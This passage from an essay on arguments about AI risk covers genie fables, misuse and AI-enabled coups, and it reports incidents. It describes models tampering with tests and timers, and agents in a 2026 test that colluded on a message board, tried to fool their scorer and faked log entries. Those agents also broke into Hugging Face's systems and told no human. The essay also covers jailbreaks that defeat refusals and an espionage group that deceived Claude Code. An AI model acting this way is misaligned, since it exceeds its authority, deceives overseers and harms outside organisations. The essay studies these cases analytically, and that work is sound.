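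The model added 36 and 59 in an odder way, using one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combining the two. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. This is a small example of good English hiding an unfamiliar process, as in Hinton's joke. However, the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

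Other researchers have compared how models and people categorize objects. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a team led by Changde Du showed models three objects at a time and asked for the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. The team could account for the answers with 66 underlying dimensions, most of which people could easily interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. These dimensions also matched patterns of activity in some regions of the human brain. Because the team inferred the dimensions from the models' choices, the study is more direct evidence that models and people make similar judgements than that they use similar mechanisms.

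*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani, LeCun and two colleagues, compared the numbers that language models use to represent words with classic psychological data on how people group things. The models' categories broadly matched human ones; for example, they grouped birds together. But the models were poor at capturing how typical an example is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It concluded that models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep detail that is useful in context.

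The comparison with aliens therefore fits current language models only in part. They share many of our categories and some of our ways of planning, but they do other things, including simple sums, in ways that few people would guess. These results come from particular models on narrow tasks, and several of those models are already old, so the results cannot establish what a superintelligence would be like, particularly one trained differently.

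Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has warned about the phrase "alien intelligence". Her 2024 essay in *Science*, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, begins with a neuroscientist's comparison of language models to a space alien that had suddenly appeared and could talk to us. She argued that such images affect how people study AI systems, how far they trust them and what laws they want. Anyone who thinks of a chatbot as an individual mind, alien or human, will be inclined to give it exams designed for people and to read too much into the scores. At a conference in December 2025, she recommended borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they have long had to test minds they cannot simply question.

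Mitchell's advice is sound whichever side is right about the danger. If models fail in ways that people don't, a good exam result is weak evidence that a system is capable or safe.

People worried about a takeover, though, are mainly concerned with what an AI system would aim for, since it could understand us very well without caring about us. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has said that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand them perfectly well, but if its goals left out what people value, the harm would be "none of its concern". Similarly, he says, a self-driving car does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

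This reply makes the finding that models share our concepts much less reassuring, but it does not show that their aims will differ from ours. Developers train for aims as well as for knowledge, and human writing contains a great deal about kindness, though it also contains villains. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers studied models that had begun to misbehave widely after training on bad answers in a single narrow subject. They found a pattern of activity in these models that was also strong when a model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model behave worse, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. The misbehavior seems to have come from something the models had learned from human writing.

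## Why an obedient machine could still do great harm

The harmful-instructions comparison requires only a machine that follows orders, not one with aims of its own as in the alien comparison, because the order itself can cause the harm. If the head of a health agency gives an AI system an order during a flu outbreak, the result depends on what the official wants and whether the order expresses it.

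| | The order captures the aim | The order misses the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Good aim: fewer people ill | No failure. Told to reduce illness, the system organises vaccinations, and fewer people fall ill. | Accident. Told to reduce recorded cases, the system closes testing sites, and the illness spreads unseen. |
| Bad aim: hide the outbreak until after an election | Misuse. Told to hide the outbreak, the system falsifies the records, and people die who could have taken precautions. | Misuse and accident together. The system also falsifies hospitals' orders for medicine, and far more people die than the official expected. |

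The system follows its order in all four cases, so obedience prevents neither accidents nor misuse. Closing the testing sites is a specification failure, which a system that understood and served the official's real aim would avoid. But progress against such accidents can make misuse worse, because the same understanding would help a dishonest official hide the outbreak more competently.

### The fables

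Speakers usually illustrate the accidents with old stories about magic. Wiener's 1960 article retold three of them: the sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw, and the fisherman and the genie. He returned to all three in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about machines and religion.

In Goethe's poem, a sorcerer leaves his apprentice to fill a water barrel. The lazy boy enchants a broom to do it. He has asked for the right thing, but he can't remember the words that stop the broom, and he nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the words in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found them. Wiener's industrial version was a bottle factory set to maximum production. Its owner could go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier.

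"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, is about what an order leaves out. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200, without saying that their son must not die for it. A man from their son's factory then tells them that he has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy.

Wiener feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A machine trained on a war game would pursue victory as its programmers had defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side. He suspected that many people would forget to include survival in that definition, because generals and missile companies would lose their purpose if everyone agreed that nuclear war was self-destructive.

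Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), an essay by the security expert Schneier and the computer scientist Raghavan, uses the same story. One reader objected that Midas could have wished for the rocks he touched to turn to gold. He could have, but that fix is obvious to us because we know how the story ends.

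Wiener's example of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* does not fit his point about literal obedience. The genie has sworn to kill whoever frees it from its jar, which makes it more like a hostile alien than like the monkey's paw. Better wording would not have helped the fisherman, who survives by tricking it back inside.

The stories also differ in whether anyone can undo the damage. Russell noted in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) that in tales with three wishes, the third often cancels the first two. In Ovid's version, Midas washes his gift away in a river. A speaker who uses the fable to support the one-try argument has to add that nobody will be able to take the wish back. Wiener said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking over.

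### From a wish to a bad outcome

The most detailed modern version is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It features an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets a result that its user has specified. The device understands nothing. The story goes as follows:

1. A fire has trapped a man's elderly mother in a building. He uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her.
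2. He wants her rescued, but the device doesn't accept English. He identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building.
3. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. She is now a long way from the centre of the building, and dead.

The man had not specified that she should be alive. He did not think to rule out an explosion, because no human rescuer would consider one. If he then forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If he specifies that she must live, he has still said nothing about burns, terror or what may happen to the people who save her. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

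That conclusion is too strong. Under the device's rules, the final chance of each future is proportional to its ordinary likelihood multiplied by the chance that the device accepts it. Suppose firefighters would ordinarily save the mother one time in 10, and an explosion would throw her clear one time in 100,000. If the device always accepts the explosion and accepts a rescue by firefighters one time in 100, the rescue is still 100 times more likely than the explosion. If it accepts the rescue only one time in a million, the explosion becomes 100 times more likely than the rescue.

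Pursuing a flawed goal moderately tends to produce ordinary results, while pursuing it to the extreme exposes the flaw. People give one another incomplete orders every day without disaster, partly because nobody carries them out to the limit. The fable is a better warning about a very powerful system that maximizes one measure than about every machine with an imperfect goal.

### Whether the literal genie is out of date

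These stories may seem old-fashioned to anyone who has used a modern chatbot. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire service.

*How I'm telling my friends about AI Safety*, a draft post for Facebook, warned that an AI system would be as literal as any other computer program. Told to bring about world peace, it might kill everyone, and told to do so without any deaths, it might put everyone in a coma. In 2025 a commenter called this "an old, bad argument", arguing that understanding what people mean is part of general intelligence. The author replied that an AI might know what people meant and not care, but thought that the distinction would not help a non-technical reader.

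It would probably help, since a reader who has talked to a chatbot can see that it isn't literal-minded and may dismiss the whole warning. The distinction isn't hard to explain with the example of a con artist, who understands his victims very well.

Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. He complained that people were citing the story as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He said the story was about how much a machine would have to *want* before it was safe to give it a wish. The original text supports him, because the only safe genie it describes shares the wisher's values.

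Russell's example of a machine that resists being switched off is a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It might disable its off switch or even kill anyone who could interfere. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, doubted in a discussion of his own essay on obedient AI that an assistant would take "go fetch me coffee" as an order to kill its owner first. He expected obedient assistants to have common sense. Another participant answered that future systems would understand common sense but would not necessarily use it to guide their reasoning.

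During training, developers reward a system for results that score well, and the system can learn to produce high scores by means that it could correctly describe as unwanted. Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests, which might edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

They think the problem is instead that AI systems still don't grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible, and they propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Such a measure would be useful, but it would not distinguish a system that misunderstood from one that understood and did the wrong thing anyway. One could test for this by describing the edited tests to the same system in a new conversation and asking whether the programmer would be pleased. If it says no, fuller instructions may not be enough,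 because the system already had the knowledge it needed.

Good behaviour on small tasks would not prove that an AI is safe. *Giving AIs safe motivations* separates two problems: getting an AI to follow instructions where a failure would be harmless, and getting it to keep following them where a failure would be dangerous. Developers can study the first problem directly. The second becomes much easier if they can rule out that the AI is only pretending to be obedient, but their methods for doing so could easily fail.

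As a remedy, Russell's 2016 article proposes a machine that aims to realise human values, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them by watching what people choose. The uncertainty gives it a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80 percent chance of helping, scored as +1, and a 20 percent chance of doing harm, scored as −3. If it always goes ahead, the average result is +0.2. If it lets its owner stop the plan whenever the plan is harmful, the average is +0.8. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that it is right, and shrinks if its owner is a poor judge.

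### How obedience helps people with bad aims

Russell gave misuse its own chapter in *Human Compatible*, separate from the one on overly intelligent AI. Wiener had earlier argued in *God and Golem, Inc.* that an obedient machine would appeal to a certain kind of master because it would be a subordinate "never talking back" and would not question his plans, even if they were morally doubtful.

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) includes an argument that depends on the fact that human subordinates sometimes object. Until now, large projects have needed the work of many people. This makes a project harder to carry out if most people would refuse to join it, and harder still if they would try to stop it when they heard about it. A plan to destroy humanity faces both obstacles. AI could remove them by letting a large project go ahead with very few people.

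Some invented numbers show how much this check might matter. If each person involved has an independent 3 percent chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 100 people stays secret about 5 percent of the time, while one that needs only five people and obedient machines stays secret about 86 percent of the time. Real plotters choose recruits for their loyalty, so the true difference could be smaller.

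A lack of skill has also limited the harm that people with willing helpers could do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, including trained scientists. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks failed because it didn't have enough skill. A capable AI might provide that skill as well as willing help.

AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the argument identifies an effect but not its size. Every step could be true even if the yearly chance of catastrophe rose only from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

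AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a related argument, called "catastrophic tools". According to this argument, some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anybody developed them, and AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them, so AI is dangerous too.

AI Impacts lists two counterarguments. The first is that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. Nuclear weapons are some evidence for this, since no country has used one in war since 1945. But only a few governments have ever had them, and those governments feared retaliation. The argument is about access spreading to people who may not fear it. The second counterargument is that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. If so, people would have more time to prepare, but the danger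 would remain.

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) accepts that some AI systems will obey bad people. He thinks the world can cope if the vast majority of AI computing power runs systems that obey responsible people, and if defenders get the benefit of AI before attackers do. AI can help make vaccines as well as viruses, so the order in which people develop these uses matters a lot. Having most of the computing power in responsible hands is less reassuring against attacks that are easy to launch and hard to stop.

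### Seizing power with few helpers

A small group might use obedient machines to rule, rather than to destroy as a lone attacker would. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, observes that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, as members of an elite KGB unit did when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991. They would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

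Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the report for the research organisation Forethought, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They describe three ways in which such systems could help a coup:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that systems serving a whole government really answer to one person.
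- A few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

The likeliest plotters, according to Forethought, are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report is a forecast about systems more capable than those it could study, so its evidence consists mainly of how past rulers have depended on other people.

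When presenting the report, Davidson and colleagues called the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, but much more neglected. The two risks may also be connected. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, they would then have an excellent opportunity to take control themselves.

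The report recommends that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. This advice conflicts with the obvious way to stop lone attackers, which is to let as few people as possible use a dangerous system. A participant in the discussion of Barak's essay thought widely available AI was the greater danger, and asked how many people could each control a mind able to invent world-destroying technology before one of them used it. Sharing with a dozen accountable institutions might avoid both extremes, but someone would have to choose those institutions.

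### When everyone means well

The table sorts aims into good and bad, but people disagree about which are which. In its "human non-alignment" argument, AI Impacts says that people who agree about what would improve the world today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The longer list includes the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss.

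One objection is that human values may be fairly similar, possibly after long reflection. Present-day cooperation is weak evidence of this, since people who lack the power to get everything they want have to compromise. The other objection is that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power, not just AI. That is true, but the amount of power matters, and a tractor doesn't allow a farmer to reorganise the world around his beliefs.

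### Who decides what the machine refuses

A natural response is to build machines that refuse bad orders. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* notes that developers already train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. But a machine that refuses some orders is less obedient, and somebody has to decide which ones it should refuse.

Barak's essay defends obedience, by which he means following the intent of instructions as well as their words, and reporting honestly on what the system has done. Such a system would not need to love humanity, and it could still carry out a harmful order.

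*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives practical reasons for building AI to follow instructions. Developers would not have to specify human values precisely, which is very hard, and the AI could help them keep it aligned as it became more capable. If they had made a mistake, an obedient system would let them correct it.

Barak includes "overly obedient AI" among the dangers. He expects governments will not willingly use systems that would leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did from the National Security Agency, or help to expose a president, as the FBI official Mark Felt did during Watergate. He also mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in 1983, who judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Barak inaccurately describes Petrov as refusing to launch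 a nuclear weapon, but the example still supports his point, since a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on.

Barak proposes that AI systems in government should follow the constitution and other laws first, and that the public should be able to request records of their instructions. He also wants people to keep making high-stakes decisions themselves, rather than simply approving whatever the AI suggests. Such a system would still be obedient, but to a ranked list of authorities. If it put the constitution above the president, it would refuse some of the president's orders. It would also have to judge what the constitution allows, sometimes within minutes, on questions that courts take months to settle. A government with bad aims might remove the constitution-first rule from the software, or change the law.

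Nobody is an obviously safe choice to set the limits. If AI companies do it, a few unelected executives will decide what everyone else can ask for. If governments do it, the limits will not restrain those governments. Leaving it to each user would mean no limits. Russell's 2016 article says that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should not help them, but a machine would need to be able to recognise those people.

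The machine could instead rely on its own judgement, but then its mistakes would become a new source of accidents. It might refuse a good order, such as one to shut down, because it had wrongly concluded that the order was wicked. One compromise is a machine that may decline to act but never resists anyone who stops or retrains it. It could behave like Petrov, but not like Snowden or Felt, who took action against their superiors. If the wrong people controlled the retraining, though, they could train the refusals away.

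### Whether warnings about misuse encourage a race

Warnings about misuse may also backfire. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a post by a worried layman, says that talk of bad actors feeds the AI arms race because it suggests that a good actor has to get the technology first. The draft Facebook post goes further and says that if one reckless person anywhere could build a disastrous AI, careful researchers might decide to build a very powerful one themselves to prevent it.

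This happened with nuclear weapons. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project, which continued after Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Barak uses nuclear weapons to make a similar point, that once one country has shown a weapon is possible, its rivals have both a motive to build their own and proof that they can.

The layman's claim about AI is an impression, without evidence that warnings about misuse have changed what companies or governments do. But it does identify a real difference between warnings about misuse and warnings about loss of control. Whoever first built a superintelligence would benefit from it only if they could control it.

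The argument for racing also depends on the winner using the prize well. But Forethought's list of likely plotters includes the heads of AI projects and heads of state who would be running the race.

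## What AI systems have done with the instructions they were given

By 2026 there was enough experience with AI systems to test the warning that instructions could lead to both accidents and misuse. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can observe their models better than anyone else but also have a commercial interest in the findings.

### A boat that went in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it, but the researchers assumed that a program trained to maximize its score would still finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other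 boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

This is a harmless version of the literal genie. The program had no concept of a race, so it could hardly have ignored what the researchers wanted, but a language model can ignore what its user wants. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

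### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented accident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private material.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

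The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

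Some of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. Events then went roughly as follows:

1. On 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.
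2. Within hours, they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. They held back because they had read a published description of the test and believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify them.
3. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer.
4. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. The next day the agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
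5. Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

OpenAI's version of the test never checked the agents' records, although the agents expected it to. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

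### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face's own investigators also thought the attackers wanted solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. They had an AI model sort the reasons given by each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of the agents had given several reasons.

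| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them to it | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

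The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and they point out that an agent might have wanted old records to learn about the scorer, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. The difference still matters for safety because companies depend on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A reliable way to fool a scorer could spoil many test results, not just the one spoiled by a stolen answer.

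### Where the literal servant stops fitting

In the fables, the wish is incomplete, as when the man with the Outcome Pump forgot to say that his mother should be alive. OpenAI told the agents which flaw to use and ruled out other methods, so its instructions had no such gap, but the agents disobeyed them.

The fable fits the agents' training better. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that models had earned rewards for similar behaviour. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy. In another, a model had to publish a post showing a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. It took control of the computer it was working on and changed the clock.

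A character in a fable makes one wish, but a trained model is shaped by both its written instructions and everything its training rewarded, and these can conflict. The break-in looks like a case in which badly specified rewards led the model to disobey its instructions. OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, which suggests but doesn't prove that the rewards caused the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training.

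Unlike the genie, the agents were not innocent, because some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task, but one agent noted that the user had authorised only the program in the test, not Hugging Face's systems. Another accepted that the attack was outside its task and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the sample that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was part of the job. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

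The agents also made sacrifices for one another, which a literal-minded servant would not do. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent, which still had a lot of working time left, hesitated, but the others persuaded it. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when it gives them a tool for doing so, and suspects that the habit carried over.

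In a sense the agents still followed instructions, but these came from each other. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. When an agent considered emailing a real researcher to request access to some data, it asked the others first. Another agent vetoed the email, calling it a manipulative trick on an outsider, and the first agent dropped the idea, although both were trying to cheat on a test.

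None of the agents told a human what was going on, and an automated search of all the records found only three to six agents that had considered it. At least 96 records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small trials. When the agents reasoned about them, they wrote about the automated scorer and rarely about hiding anything from people.

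The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were often millions of words long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material behind these findings. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main facts are more certain because OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed the break-in too.

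### Before and after July

OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared system. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the system and took it down. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had found another way to leave messages.

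This case bears on the one-try argument, which concerns how much people learn from failures they survive. OpenAI had two months of small failures before the large one. Its repairs blocked the routes the agents had used but did not make them less willing to look for new ones. Part of the problem was ordinary human error, since the managers responsible for such incidents did not know how significant the message board was. Better communication might have prevented the attack without any advance in alignment.

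Like OpenAI's models, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in security tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that by September Anthropic had found four cases of a model entering other organisations' systems without permission.

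Members of the public were using better-protected systems. After the break-in, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks the computers around it when given an ExploitGym task. OpenAI says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is the company's own measurement. It is reassuring about products already on sale, but less so about the most capable models, which a company first runs in its own laboratories, sometimes with safeguards turned off to see what the model can do.

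In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. The state alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the 80 losses of control were not necessarily 80 successful attacks.

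### An espionage campaign with few people

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) made public the best-known case of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

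People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude did most of the rest, including searching for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

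Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like these, so the group lied to it, claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small jobs that each looked innocent. Claude was more like an employee whose boss has lied about the business than a willing henchman. This weakens the hope that training a machine to refuse bad orders will provide the same safeguard as a human subordinate's conscience, because the machine has to know that the order is bad. Criminals deceive human employees too, but someone who had worked in an office for weeks might have noticed something that did not fit the story.

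Claude also frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

The campaign is good evidence that AI can save a skilled group a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence that AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them, because the group seems to have been professional and well funded, and relied mostly on hacking tools that anybody can get. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt something similar, but it has not observed this. Most of the details come only from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has published an equivalent of the METR investigation.

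Other cases have followed. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 code names like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The list shows that the problem extends beyond one group, but not how much harm each group did.

### How often models comply with harmful requests

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko et al., 2025) measures how often AI models refuse harmful requests, using a fixed set of 110 tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that take an agent several steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused about half of them when asked plainly, but only about one in seven when the researchers added a standard piece of text designed to defeat refusals.

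Newer safeguards are harder to defeat. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested. For requests about biological weapons, this took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

In a study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in September 2025, participants told either a language model or another person to report the results of die rolls, where a false report earned more money. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out an instruction to cheat outright. Specific warnings against cheating on the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The difference between models and people supports the argument that human helpers act as a check that replacing them with machines might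 remove. It is a small test of that argument, because people who won't lie about a die roll for a stranger might still join a coup for a cause, and a model's behavior in the die task may not predict whether it would help with a coup either.

Tests like these give a rate, which a single incident cannot, but they are less informative about a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If a model refuses a certain request 99 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A company can ban people who keep asking, as Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, but only if it notices them and controls access to the model.

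### Whether the help makes a difference

A model can answer a harmful question without helping anyone do harm. The best evidence on this point goes against the warning. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

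The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the trial can show what difference the models made, unlike a count of refusals or an account of an attack. It suggests that the main obstacle for novices is practical skill, which is hard to learn from a screen. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons suggest the same.

But nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from about 0.7 to 2.6 times, so the models may have hindered people or helped them considerably.

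The more serious limit is that the participants used models from the middle of 2025, and several generations have appeared since. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The trial also measured how ordinary novices did on average, while the warning is about the rare person who is unusually able and persistent.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim of uplift doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a newer model and people with money and expertise, who might benefit from advice that a novice could not put into practice. But it is a company's judgement of its own model, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A trial with experts would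 be more informative, though running one safely and recruiting enough experts would be hard.

### Why no incident settles the question of catastrophe

The number of reported incidents is growing quickly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. An "incident" can be anything from a suspicious request to a break-in, and the count means little unless we know how many agents were running, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one test.

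People may also blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November 2026, technical problems hit Microsoft, the US airline regulator and a large US bank. The Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations have instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

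Even the break-in at Hugging Face lacked much of what a catastrophe would require. It shows that agents will knowingly exceed their authority, cooperate in large numbers without permission and defeat a real company's defences. But they were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they sought power for its own sake or meant to harm anyone. They also did little to resist when Hugging Face shut them out. One agent that lost its access concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters more for catastrophic risk than how much damage they did in July.

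The fact that people stopped the agents should not be reassuring. Hugging Face could revoke their credentials because the agents had not gained enough control to prevent it, but more capable agents might gain that control. Agents also went on compromising OpenAI's own systems for several more days.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved similarly could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For this to happen, agents would have to become much better at hacking, and companies would have to fail to correct the behaviour that appeared in July. The financial damage might then be similar to that of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which is terrible but far from human extinction. The greater worry would be whether people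 could regain control of the computers.

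## Experiments on whether these arguments persuade

Few researchers have tested well whether warnings about AI change people's minds, and hardly any of the tests used the three comparisons.

### Eight hundred arguments and no ranking

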